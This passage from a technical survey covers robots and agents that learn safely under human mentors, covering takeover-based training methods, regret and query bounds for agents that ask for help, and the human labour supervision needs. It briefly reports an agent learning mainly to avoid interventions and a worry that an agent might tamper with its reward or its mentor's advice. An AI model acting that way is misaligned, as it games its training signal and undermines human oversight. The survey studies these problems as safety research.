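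*UniIntervene* (2026) automates most of the takeovers. When the robot's estimated value stalls or falls for some time, software steers it back toward more promising states. This reduced human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods and raised average success by 8.6%. Those figures also measure task progress rather than safety.

### When a rescue hides the mistake

Even without a bonus, a rescue can lead a critic to overvalue the mistake that came before it. If the mentor rescues the robot and then completes the task, the episode ends with the task reward, and a critic that learns from whole-episode outcomes will credit part of that reward to the robot's mistake. Physical Intelligence's step predictions could have the same problem, because the mistake and the correction belong to the same successful episode.

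*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by lowering the scores of up to ten robot actions before each takeover. A separate network, trained on successful human control, proposes a reference action for each state. The critic learns to score those earlier robot actions below the reference action by at least the amount one step lowers the score. In the corridor, this would lower the scores of the moves that brought the robot to the stairwell, whereas Q-OIL leaves those scores unchanged.

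The person can also mark a state as unrecoverable. The critic then learns to value it as if the robot would keep receiving the per-step penalty and never succeed. With a penalty of 0.05 per step and γ = 0.9, for example, a state from which the robot fails for the next ten steps would be worth about −0.33. Unlike a takeover penalty, this label trains the critic on how bad the state is, whether or not the mentor reacted in time.

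On five real tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90% unassisted success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%. The comparisons with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger covered success, intervention rate and episode length, but not how often the robot reached an unrecoverable state, which would have measured safety more directly.

### Mentors who step in at different times

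Penalising the agent just before each takeover assumes that the mentor's timing is informative. To test how consistent people are, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *GAINS* showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The same behaviour can therefore bring a penalty on one occasion and not on another.

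GAINS gives the robot a reward of 10 for success and −1 just before a takeover. In simulation, it also gives −1 for a safety violation. The success reward gives the robot a reason to act, which RLIF's penalty alone does not. When Zhang and colleagues ran RLIF without a success reward on a cabinet-opening task, for about 3,000 steps it performed about as well as a version with one, then rapidly got worse because it was learning mainly to avoid interventions.

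The critic in GAINS predicts a range of outcomes for each action, from worst to best, where an ordinary critic predicts only the average. Before each move, the robot draws several actions from its policy, averages the lower part of each action's range, and takes the action with the highest average.

For example, a quick push might succeed at once 80% of the time and cause a safety violation 20% of the time. Its average score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8. A careful push that always succeeds 11 steps later scores 10 × 0.97^11 = 7.2, using the discount factor in GAINS. An ordinary critic, which averages all outcomes, rates the quick push higher. If the robot instead averages only the worst 70% of outcomes, the quick push scores 6.9 and the careful push rates higher.

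The fraction of the range to include has to be tuned. Averaging the worst 90% would raise the quick push back to 7.6, and this setting made learning less efficient in the experiments. Averaging only the worst 10% slowed early learning on a simple task because the robot gave too little weight to possible success.

Zhang and colleagues did measure accidents, though only in simulation, counting a safety violation when the robot left its workspace, moved too fast or collided with itself. On a task of pushing three boxes into place, the finished policy had no violations and succeeded 94% of the time. Its success rate was 44 percentage points above that of RLIF with the success reward added, and 67 above that of HIL-SERL. Without the pessimistic choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and the robot averaged 28 more violations over training.

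Another test showed why success and safety need separate measures. When the researchers replaced GAINS's rule for handling large prediction errors with the standard rule, the robot committed fewer violations, but its success rate fell by 30.7%. It was more cautious partly because it was learning the task more slowly.

Several details make the simulated comparison less realistic. People decided when to intervene, but trained programs supplied the corrections. For the box task and a rope-straightening task, where GAINS had its clearest lead, those programs had been trained with GAINS. HIL-SERL also started without the recorded demonstrations it normally uses. On two easier tasks, a method based largely on imitation did about as well as GAINS, probably because the corrections were so reliable.

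GAINS passed a 90% success rate in 35 to 60 minutes with human corrections on two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. These trials had no penalty for safety violations because the researchers could not allow any.

The size of that penalty also limits the safety that GAINS can guarantee. The penalty for a safety violation is a tenth of the reward for a success, although a violation also ends the episode and any chance of success. That may be reasonable for a box that slides off a table, but a designer would still want a mentor or a blocker to prevent a fall down the stairwell, however pessimistic the robot is.

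### Treating takeovers as preferences

A takeover can also guide the policy directly, without changing the reward. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, record the mentor's action as preferred and the action the robot had proposed as rejected. HACO records the same pair but uses it to train the critic. In OHP-RL, the critic learns only from the task reward and the actions that the robot or mentor carried out. The pair adds a second term to the policy's training:

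loss = β(s) · (distance from a to a_mentor − distance from a to a_rejected)

Here a is the action the policy would choose now. Suppose 0 means pressing straight down on a bell, which is the mentor's action, and 1 means pushing it sideways, which the mentor rejected. If the policy now chooses 0.8, the part in brackets is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Moving to 0.2 lowers it to −0.6, so training pushes the policy toward the mentor's action.

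The weight β(s) sets how strongly the mentor's preference counts in each state. In states where the mentor took over, it learns to match this value:

β = σ(Q(s, a_mentor) − Q(s, a))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when the two actions score the same and 0.73 when the mentor's action scores 1 higher. As the robot's choice improves, the mentor's preference loses influence. A separate term pushes β toward 0 in states the robot handled alone, so that a correction in one place doesn't affect behaviour everywhere.

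Mo and colleagues trained a real robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a soft bag of sand, then tested each policy without human intervention. One of the methods they compared was SiLRI, which trains a separate network to imitate corrections and keeps the robot's policy close to that network.

| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sand bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
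| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP, adapted | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |

OHP-RL had a clear lead only on the ball task. HACO's low scores fit the idea that a robot needs the task reward here, because HACO and the purely imitative HG-DAgger were the only methods that did not use it. HIL-SERL did much worse here, and in the Q-OIL and GAINS experiments, than in its original study. The tasks, training budgets and mentors all differed, so the perfect scores in the original study may depend on conditions that other laboratories did not reproduce.

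On the bell task, fixing β at 0.5 cut success from 100% to 76%, even though the learned weight averaged close to 0.5. The learned weight did better because it was highest near the bell, where a sideways approach could tip the bell over. Training on preferences without the task reward reduced success to 34%.

Mo and colleagues measured success, time and intervention rate, but did not count accidents. Their evidence on safety consists of example paths. In these, the robot trained with preferences came down on the bell from above, while one trained without them moved sideways near its surface.

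In the main sand-bag experiment, the mentor moved the robot back near a good path to the goal. They also tested a more protective style of mentoring, in which the mentor only moved the robot away from danger. Success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, which depends more on copying the mentor. The corridor robot's mentor gives this second kind of help, only keeping the robot away from the stairwell. These corrections reveal little about where the far end is, so the robot needs a learning method that can find the way there from the task reward.

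## What can be proved about an agent that asks for help

The robot experiments lasted thousands of steps in settings that researchers chose, so they cannot rule out a rare catastrophe elsewhere, but a proof covers every environment that meets its assumptions. In three theoretical approaches, an agent has no safe policy of its own but can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Each approach comes with a proof that the agent can do well while asking less and less often. The approaches differ mainly in what they require of the mentor and in whether the agent can eventually outperform the mentor.

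### Regret and the number of questions

Regret is the gap between the mentor's performance and the agent's. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Plaut and colleagues measure performance by the chance of completing all T steps without a catastrophe. Suppose action a in state s avoids catastrophe at step t with probability μ_t(s, a), provided none has happened already. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the overall chance, and the regret is:

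regret = log(mentor's overall chance) − log(agent's overall chance)

If the mentor would finish safely 99% of the time and the agent 90%, the regret is log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095. The agent never observes μ, because in practice people see whether an accident happened, not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

The number of questions should be sublinear in T, the number of steps, meaning that the share of steps on which the agent asks falls toward zero as runs get longer. If the agent asked √T questions, for example, it would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in a million (0.1%).

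Learning theory usually requires regret to grow sublinearly with the number of steps, T. That is too weak for catastrophes, because it would permit 1,000 crashes in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues instead require total regret to approach zero as T grows. An agent can't undo a risk it has already taken, so its total regret does not shrink during a run. Longer runs have lower total regret because the agent uses stricter settings from the start when it knows that T is large.

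Low regret means the agent does nearly as well as its mentor, so it doesn't guarantee safety if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a 0.01% risk at each step gets through 10,000 steps safely 37% of the time, and an agent with zero regret does the same. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system.

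### Why asking rarely can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help on a fixed share of steps forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses a simple world in which each state is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two actions. Suppose this range has 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, which rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern.

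An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and about half its guesses are wrong. Over a million steps, it takes the risky action about 450,000 times, each time with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of finishing safely is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to finish safely.

The construction needs more sections than the agent has questions, but fewer than it has steps, because adding sections lowers the risk of a wrong choice. With a million sections, the average risk would be only 1 in 4 million, and even an agent that was wrong at every step would finish safely about 78% of the time. If the number of questions is sublinear in the number of steps, a suitable number of sections always exists for long enough runs.

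### Two assumptions that make the problem solvable

In the world with 10,000 sections, the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for each possible pattern of answers. Suppose the mentor turns back whenever the edge of a drop is closer than some cut-off distance. Rules of this kind have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off makes the mentor turn back at the larger of two distances and continue at the smaller. The policies in the counterexample have a VC dimension of 10,000, and it grows without limit as T does.

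A finite VC dimension is enough if the states contain some randomness, meaning that no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. Otherwise, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes an opponent can force by choosing the states. If a rule depends on a cut-off with a million possible values, an opponent who always picks the middle of the remaining range can force about 20 mistakes. With infinitely many possible values, the number of mistakes is unlimited, so the guarantee covers such a rule only when the states are random enough.

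The other assumption is local generalization, which says that an action the mentor chose in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state:

|μ_t(s, π_mentor(s)) − μ_t(s, π_mentor(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

The two terms on the left are the chances of avoiding catastrophe in the present state s, one with the mentor's action for s and the other with the action the mentor chose in s′. The right side is the distance between the two states multiplied by a constant L. If the mentor says that a doctor can ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. With L = 0.5 per millimetre, copying the earlier answer would add at most 5 percentage points of risk.

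Both assumptions matter. The world with 10,000 sections satisfies local generalization, but its policies are not learnable. Conversely, if any departure from the mentor's choice were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for some learnable classes.

The corridor shows how demanding local generalization can be. Moving right is safe in one cell and fatal in the next, so L must be at least 1 per cell. For neighbouring cells, the inequality then requires only that two probabilities differ by at most 1, which is always true. An answer in one cell therefore gives no assurance about the next, and the robot has to ask in each one. Including the distance to the nearest drop in the state description would put the dangerous cell far from the safe ones.

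The agent needs a perfect measure of the distance between states in a description that satisfies the inequality, but it does not need to know L or how to describe the state well. Plaut and colleagues compare this measure to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The practical novelty scores described earlier were far from perfect, since several networks could agree while a car was heading into danger.

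### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which predicts what the mentor would do, with a check on whether the present state is familiar. At each step:

1. The learner proposes an action. It keeps a weight for each of many candidate policies, and the more weight there is behind an action, the more likely it is to propose that action.
2. The agent searches its memory for earlier questions that the mentor answered with the same action, and finds the one whose state is nearest to the present state.
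3. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, or if no such question exists, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to its memory.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks for help at random on a small share of steps, and the mentor's answers train the learner. In one version, after each of these answers, the learner multiplies the weight of every candidate policy that disagreed with the mentor by e^(−1), about 0.37, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

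Suppose the learner proposes turning right and ε is 0.1. The closest state in memory is only 0.02 away, but the mentor went straight there. The closest state in which the mentor turned right is 0.4 away. The agent asks for help because the mentor's action in the closer state is evidence only that going straight is safe.

Whenever the agent acts without asking, the mentor has chosen the same action in a state no more than ε away, so by local generalization a wrong choice adds at most Lε to the risk. The learner limits the number of wrong choices, and if it makes R of them on average, the total added risk is at most LεR. A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but makes more states count as unfamiliar, so the agent asks more often.

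### How many questions that takes

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions in the description of the state. The number of questions then grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is sublinear for every n, but the exponent is 0.75 in one dimension, 0.83 in two and 0.92 in five. Ignoring constants, that gives:

| Dimensions | Questions in 1,000,000 steps | Share of steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
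|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | 10^24 |

The delivery robot in the PVP4Real experiments took five steps per second. At that rate, 10^8 steps would take about 230 days and 10^12 would take more than 6,000 years. A robot that sees through a camera would need far more than five dimensions. With 20 dimensions, the formula gives 720,000 questions in a million steps.

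Most of these questions are the random ones that train the learner. Covering a space of width 1 with familiar states takes about 1/ε^n questions, which is 1,000 in one dimension and 100,000 in five. This part of the bound also grows as the n-th power of the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. In five dimensions, doubling that distance from 1 to 2 raises it from 100,000 questions to 3.2 million, which is more than the number of steps. Measuring distance in larger units does not help, because it raises L by the same factor.

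The safety bound is also weak at this scale. The added risk shrinks as L · T^(−1/(2n+2)), multiplied by a factor that includes the VC dimension and log T. In one dimension, with L and the VC dimension both equal to 1, a million steps give 0.032 × 13.8, or about 0.44, before the hidden constants. So the theorem would allow the agent's chance of finishing safely to be 44 percentage points below the mentor's. In five dimensions the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees neither sparse supervision nor low risk in runs of a practical length, although an actual agent might do much better than these worst-case limits.

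Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Keeping track of the candidate policies also takes a lot of computation. They expect a set of recorded examples to help considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking for help.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

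A robot that stands still avoids catastrophe but is useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) extends the guarantee to reward in environments where some steps are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues now define regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that chose wrongly would have regret T − 1, because the mentor would collect a reward of 1 at every later step and the agent would collect nothing.

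The algorithm stays the same. The new part is the proof, which splits the regret in two by asking what the mentor would have earned in the states that the agent visited:

regret = (mentor's reward in the mentor's states − mentor's reward in the agent's states) + (mentor's reward in the agent's states − agent's reward in the agent's states)

The first bracket is the loss from ending up in worse states, and the second is the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. If the robot takes a clumsy step in the corridor, the second bracket grows by the reward lost at that step. If it falls down the stairwell, the first bracket grows at every later step, because even the mentor could earn no reward from the bottom.

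The first bracket is harder because some steps are irreversible. Here the researchers apply local generalization to the state an action leads to. Copying the mentor's action from a state ε away changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε. In outline, summing these changes over all the agent's mistakes limits the total chance that it leaves a course the mentor might have followed. If it leaves, it can lose at most 1 unit of reward per step, or T in all. An agent with a total risk of 0.03 over a million steps would therefore lose at most about 30,000 of a possible million on average.

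This is why the total risk had to approach zero in the earlier result. If the risk stayed constant as T grew, the agent could lose reward in proportion to T and never catch up with the mentor. Ignoring the logarithm, the risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the loss grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and the average loss per step approaches zero.

Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for environments with irreversible steps and infinitely many states. In one previous method, the agent asked the mentor for demonstrations that continued from its current state, but in the worst case both the regret and the number of demonstrations grew in proportion to T. The exponent comes mostly from having to learn about an n-dimensional space one region at a time, not from irreversibility. An older bound for agents that learn alone in worlds where every error is recoverable has the same exponent.

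The algorithm never uses the reward. Its learner only predicts the mentor's actions, so it has no way to find a better policy than the mentor's. If the corridor mentor always took a long detour, the robot would learn the detour.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by its worst result in the most probable world models, does use the reward, and it needs no measure of distance between states. A number β sets its pessimism, because the agent keeps just enough models for their combined belief to exceed β. In symbols, its rule is:

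choose π to maximise the minimum of V_ν(π) over the models ν that it keeps

Here V_ν(π) is the value of policy π in model ν, from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% to four models. A shortcut scores 0.9 in three of them, but in the 8% model the floor collapses and it scores 0. A longer route scores 0.6 in all four. With β = 0.85, the agent keeps only the first two models and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the 8% model, so the shortcut's worst score is 0 and the agent takes the longer route.

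To decide whether to ask, the agent compares its own best worst-case score, Y, with an estimate of the mentor's score, X, based on a randomly drawn world model and mentor model. It lets the mentor act if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

where Z is a new random number at each step, for example between 0 and 2. If the agent has settled on the longer route, Y is 0.6. If it draws a world in which the shortcut is safe and a mentor who would take it, X is 0.9, and the agent asks with a probability of 0.3/2, or 15%. If the mentor then crosses safely, the model with the collapsing floor loses its credibility and the agent can start using the shortcut. If the mentor keeps choosing the longer route, the agent learns that too, X falls to about 0.6, and it stops asking.

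When Y is 0, every plan ends in the worst possible outcome in at least one of the models, so the agent always asks.

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the true world and the true mentor are among the models the agent considers:

- In the long run, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's.
- The probability of asking approaches zero.
- For any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it for the first time.

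The third result applies even if nobody can describe the event in advance, as long as the agent's models are complex enough to detect it. The proof uses a copy of the true world in which all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy and the true world predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the agent favour one over the other. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the copy among its models, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case score of 0. The agent then either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

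The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true world and c is its belief in the copy divided by its belief in the true world. These numbers can be very small. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, an agent with β = 0.95 has a bound of 5,000, which is useless for a probability. To bring the bound down to 1%, β would have to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent becomes confident about the true world before it starts making decisions. With w close to 1, β = 0.99999 would be enough in this example.

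The result on events does not cover anything the mentor causes, so safety still depends on the mentor being safe. It also does not distinguish bad events from good ones. A highly pessimistic agent leaves harmless novelties to the mentor too, and in the limit it never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

The agent can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among the things the mentor sometimes does. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic the agent is.

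As Plaut and colleagues point out, the result on performance does not count earlier errors against the agent, because it compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's present position. An agent that had already fallen down the stairwell could still meet this standard, so protection from the fall depends entirely on β.

None of the results includes a time bound. The agent will eventually match the mentor and almost stop asking for help, but the proofs don't limit how many questions it asks before then. No one can run the agent in its general form. Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, and acknowledge that it is tractable only when the set of models is very simple.

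### A mentor who only has to be safe and occasionally right

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves limits on both regret and the number of questions the agent asks by assuming a much smaller world, with a finite number of states and actions. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves.

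In every state, Kosoy's mentor must avoid actions that permanently reduce the reward still available, which Kosoy calls entering a trap. The mentor must also take an action that is best in the long run with a probability above some small number ε, but can otherwise act at random. If every action were safe, a mentor who chose at random would qualify, and an agent that always asked that mentor for help would never do well.

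At the start of each block of time, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never enters traps, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent lets the mentor act and watches what they do.

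Suppose the corridor robot doesn't know which of ten cells is beside the stairwell, so it has ten hypotheses. In all of them, the mentor chooses at random among the safe moves. Moving forward is always safe, so the robot can do it without asking. If it plans to move right in the fourth cell, it has to ask, because under one hypothesis the mentor would never do that. If the mentor moves right, that hypothesis is false, and the robot can move right there without asking from then on. If the mentor repeatedly does something else, the robot becomes increasingly convinced that the stairwell is there.

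Every question is informative, because the agent asks only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do. It starts with a limited amount of uncertainty, so the expected number of questions is limited too. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because a single far-fetched hypothesis could otherwise keep it asking for a very long time. It might discard the true hypothesis and then misjudge which actions are safe. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most the threshold multiplied by one less than the number of hypotheses, so with ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001, it is at most 0.9%.

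Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy rather than the mentor. The average regret shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of questions grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), where the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. For a horizon of a million steps, this would be 32 questions, a thousandth of the figure for Plaut and colleagues' agent in one dimension.

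But the bound also contains large factors that depend on N, ε and the number of actions. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, they raise 32 to about 13,500. With 100 hypotheses, the figure is about 720,000, nearly as many questions as steps. The limit on regret is weaker still. With ten hypotheses it is at least 2.4 per step, although rewards only range from 0 to 1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take a horizon of more than 300 billion steps. These figures leave out one further constant. An actual agent could still need far less help, because Kosoy derived the worst-case limits from tighter ones for the average over all the hypotheses.

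The agent also has to know γ before it starts, because its block length and its threshold for discarding hypotheses both depend on γ. For anything much more complicated than the corridor, it is hard to write a list of possible worlds that is short enough for the agent to check and sure to contain the true one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit where Kosoy was a research associate, described two extensions in its announcement *New paper* (2019). In one, under certain assumptions, the agent never lets anything tamper with its reward or the mentor's advice. This addresses Cohen and Hutter's worry that the agent might take over the keyboard. In the other, the agent can deal with catastrophes that the mentor could not have prevented alone. The standard version rules these out by assuming that the mentor always avoids traps.

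### What each guarantee asks of the mentor

| | Plaut and colleagues | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Any number of states, with a measure of distance | Any that the agent's models include | Finite states and hypotheses |
| Mentor | Follows one fixed rule from a learnable class | Matches one of the agent's mentor models and does not cause the catastrophe | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action |
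| Reward the agent approaches | The mentor's | At least the mentor's | The best possible |
| Limit on questions | Close to the number of steps | None for any finite time | Slow growth, but with large factors for the number of hypotheses |

Plaut and colleagues' proof assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. The operators in the GAINS study were not this consistent, since they marked different moments when they watched the same video again. The other two approaches allow the mentor to choose at random.

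Kosoy's mentor can be unskilled but must never make a fatal mistake. If the mentor steers the corridor robot into the stairwell even once in 10,000 moves, the theorem gives no guarantee. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee weakens only gradually, because the agent ends up with about the same risk as the mentor.

An agent can surpass the mentor only if it learns from something besides the mentor's choices. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Kosoy's both observe rewards. Kosoy's relies on the mentor to learn which actions are safe, whereas Cohen and Hutter's is safe because it is pessimistic, and it asks for help mainly when the mentor might earn more reward. A nervous mentor who wanders the corridor but never goes near the stairwell could teach Kosoy's robot to walk straight to the far end, while Plaut and colleagues' robot would learn to wander because it learns only from the mentor's choices.

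## Measuring and reducing the human attention required

Most of the robot experiments report an intervention rate, the share of training steps on which the mentor acts, while the theoretical results count questions. Neither number measures the total time a mentor spends, which also includes watching, labelling outcomes and resetting the scene.

### What a 5% intervention rate leaves out

Suppose a robot arm practises a one-minute task 600 times, which takes 10 hours, and the mentor controls it for 5% of the steps. The mentor steers for half an hour in total. But if the mentor has to notice the danger, they must also watch the other nine and a half hours, so a 5% intervention rate still requires their attention for all 10 hours. After each attempt, they might also spend 2 seconds recording whether it succeeded and 15 seconds putting the objects back.

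| Work | Mentor watches throughout | Robot always asks when it needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | 9.5 hours | none |
| Acting | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Labelling | 0.3 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Resetting | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Total | 12.8 hours | 3.3 hours |

Lowering the intervention rate from 5% to 1% would not shorten the first mentor's day. The second mentor spends three quarters of their time on resets, which the intervention rate does not count.

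Intervening can also take longer than a designer expects. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that, relative to the length of the best path, interventions took all eight participants longer than full demonstrations did. One likely reason is that a person who takes over has to start from wherever the robot got stuck.

### Labelling dangers that an agent rarely attempts

Saunders and colleagues derived a formula for the time a person needs to train a blocker. The blocker must see a certain number of attempted catastrophes, N. If the agent attempts one in every ρ observations, the person has to check ρ × N observations to collect them. With t seconds for each observation, this gives:

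labour = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the mentor took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples of such attempts. The mentor's labour was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio was that low only because the agent was new. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, the labour would have been 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days around the clock, or 67 weeks at 40 hours a week.

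Collecting each example of a catastrophe takes the mentor about two minutes with the new agent and 22 hours with the careful one. Labeling the remaining dangers therefore takes longer as an agent becomes more careful. An algorithm that learns faster can increase the total labeling time, because the agent stops attempting catastrophes before the mentor has collected enough examples. Working faster helps only a little. At 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues give as the human limit, the careful agent would still need 14 days of labeling.

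The same arithmetic applies to a mentor who returns later to update a blocker. When the Road Runner agent was exploiting the first blocker, it died about once every 500 frames. At the labelling speed in Pong, a returning mentor would have found a death the blocker had missed about every seven minutes. The corrected blocker let through one death in 10,000 frames, so finding each new example would have taken more than two hours.

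Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the human time required, such as having the mentor explain what made an action catastrophic so that the blocker needs fewer examples. Suppose each explanation takes 30 seconds and halves the number of examples to 60. The explanations would add half an hour but save 2.2 hours with the new Pong agent and 55 days with the careful one, so explanations help most when catastrophes are rare.

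The mentor could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in places where the blocker has proved reliable. The software that calls the mentor back must then detect every new kind of catastrophe. In environments where actions can be delayed, the software could hold any unfamiliar action until the mentor has time to judge it.

Another suggested way to lower ρ is to make the agent look for trouble early, while the mentor is there to block it. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms that fail at their tasks. In one example, a policy succeeded 86% of the time overall, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. These figures imply that it failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and 1% elsewhere. An operator supervising 50 attempts would see about 7 failures if the starting positions were evenly spread, compared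 with 27 if they were all in the hard quarter.

In Mulligan, the operator starts some attempts where the robot has just failed and the rest in the positions the robot has explored least. If a correction would teach only how to recover from a mistake, such as picking up a dropped object, the operator also goes back to the start and demonstrates the whole task. With the same number of supervised attempts, choosing starts this way worked better than spreading them evenly. On three real tasks, the final success rate was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than with HG-DAgger, though part of that gain came from a critic that chose among the policy's actions.

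Mulligan finds failures by running the policy for 50 attempts per round without intervention. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is a dropped nut. For the robot beside the stairwell, the mentor would have to keep blocking during those attempts and count the blocked moves as failures.

### Late and tired mentors

As a policy improves, the operator has less to do and may start to trust the robot to correct its own mistakes. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, observed late takeovers when people supervised a car in a simple driving simulator. Sometimes people did not react in time. Other times they saw the car drifting and waited to see whether it would recover, in some cases taking control too late to prevent a crash. The researchers had asked people to tolerate larger mistakes as training went on, but they report that delays also arose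 naturally.

To measure the effect on learning, they trained a simulated humanoid robot with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late the supervisor stepped in. The supervisor was a program, because the humanoid is too hard for a person to control.

| Average delay | Reward | Early terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Medium | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

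The long delays cut the reward by a fifth and tripled the early terminations. Zhu and colleagues explain the loss with the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the mentor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid a tree at close range but not how to stay on the path, so it will veer off again and the mentor will have to intervene again.

Late takeovers also introduce errors into methods that treat the absence of an intervention as approval. Policies trained with one such method, EIL, crashed or left the road in every highway test. Policies trained with HG-DAgger, which learns only from the mentor's actions, did so in 85% of tests.

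Zhu and colleagues' own method, LfDI, asks the person to rate how late each takeover was. A rating of 1 means the car had made a minor mistake, 2 that it would have crashed within ten steps, 3 that it needed help immediately, and 4 that the help came too late. The software uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. If a mentor with a tolerance of 3 stepped in during one stretch, and a mentor with a tolerance of 1 let another pass, the first stretch must have been worse. If the strict mentor stepped in and the tolerant one did not, either stretch could be worse, so the software draws no conclusion. It learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons, and the policy learns to avoid high-cost actions even in states where nobody took over.

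On the highway, LfDI reduced early endings to 34% and nearly doubled the distance travelled compared with HG-DAgger. The gains were smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and at a junction (40% against 45%). The highway result used more than 2,200 rated interventions, plus extra unsupervised driving in which every crash counted as a rating of 4. Without the unsupervised driving, the rate of early endings was 50%, so part of the improvement depended on allowing the car to crash.

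An agent that asks for help can adjust when it asks. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), an expert's correction after a late takeover lowers the threshold for the next request, so the robot asks sooner. This raised success on both tasks in a simulated comparison.

People hesitate or move abruptly as they take control, so the start of even a well-timed takeover is poor training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes a fleet of 96 robots, therefore discards the beginning of each takeover. Its policy learns from one-second sequences of human control, so a shorter takeover usually contributes nothing.

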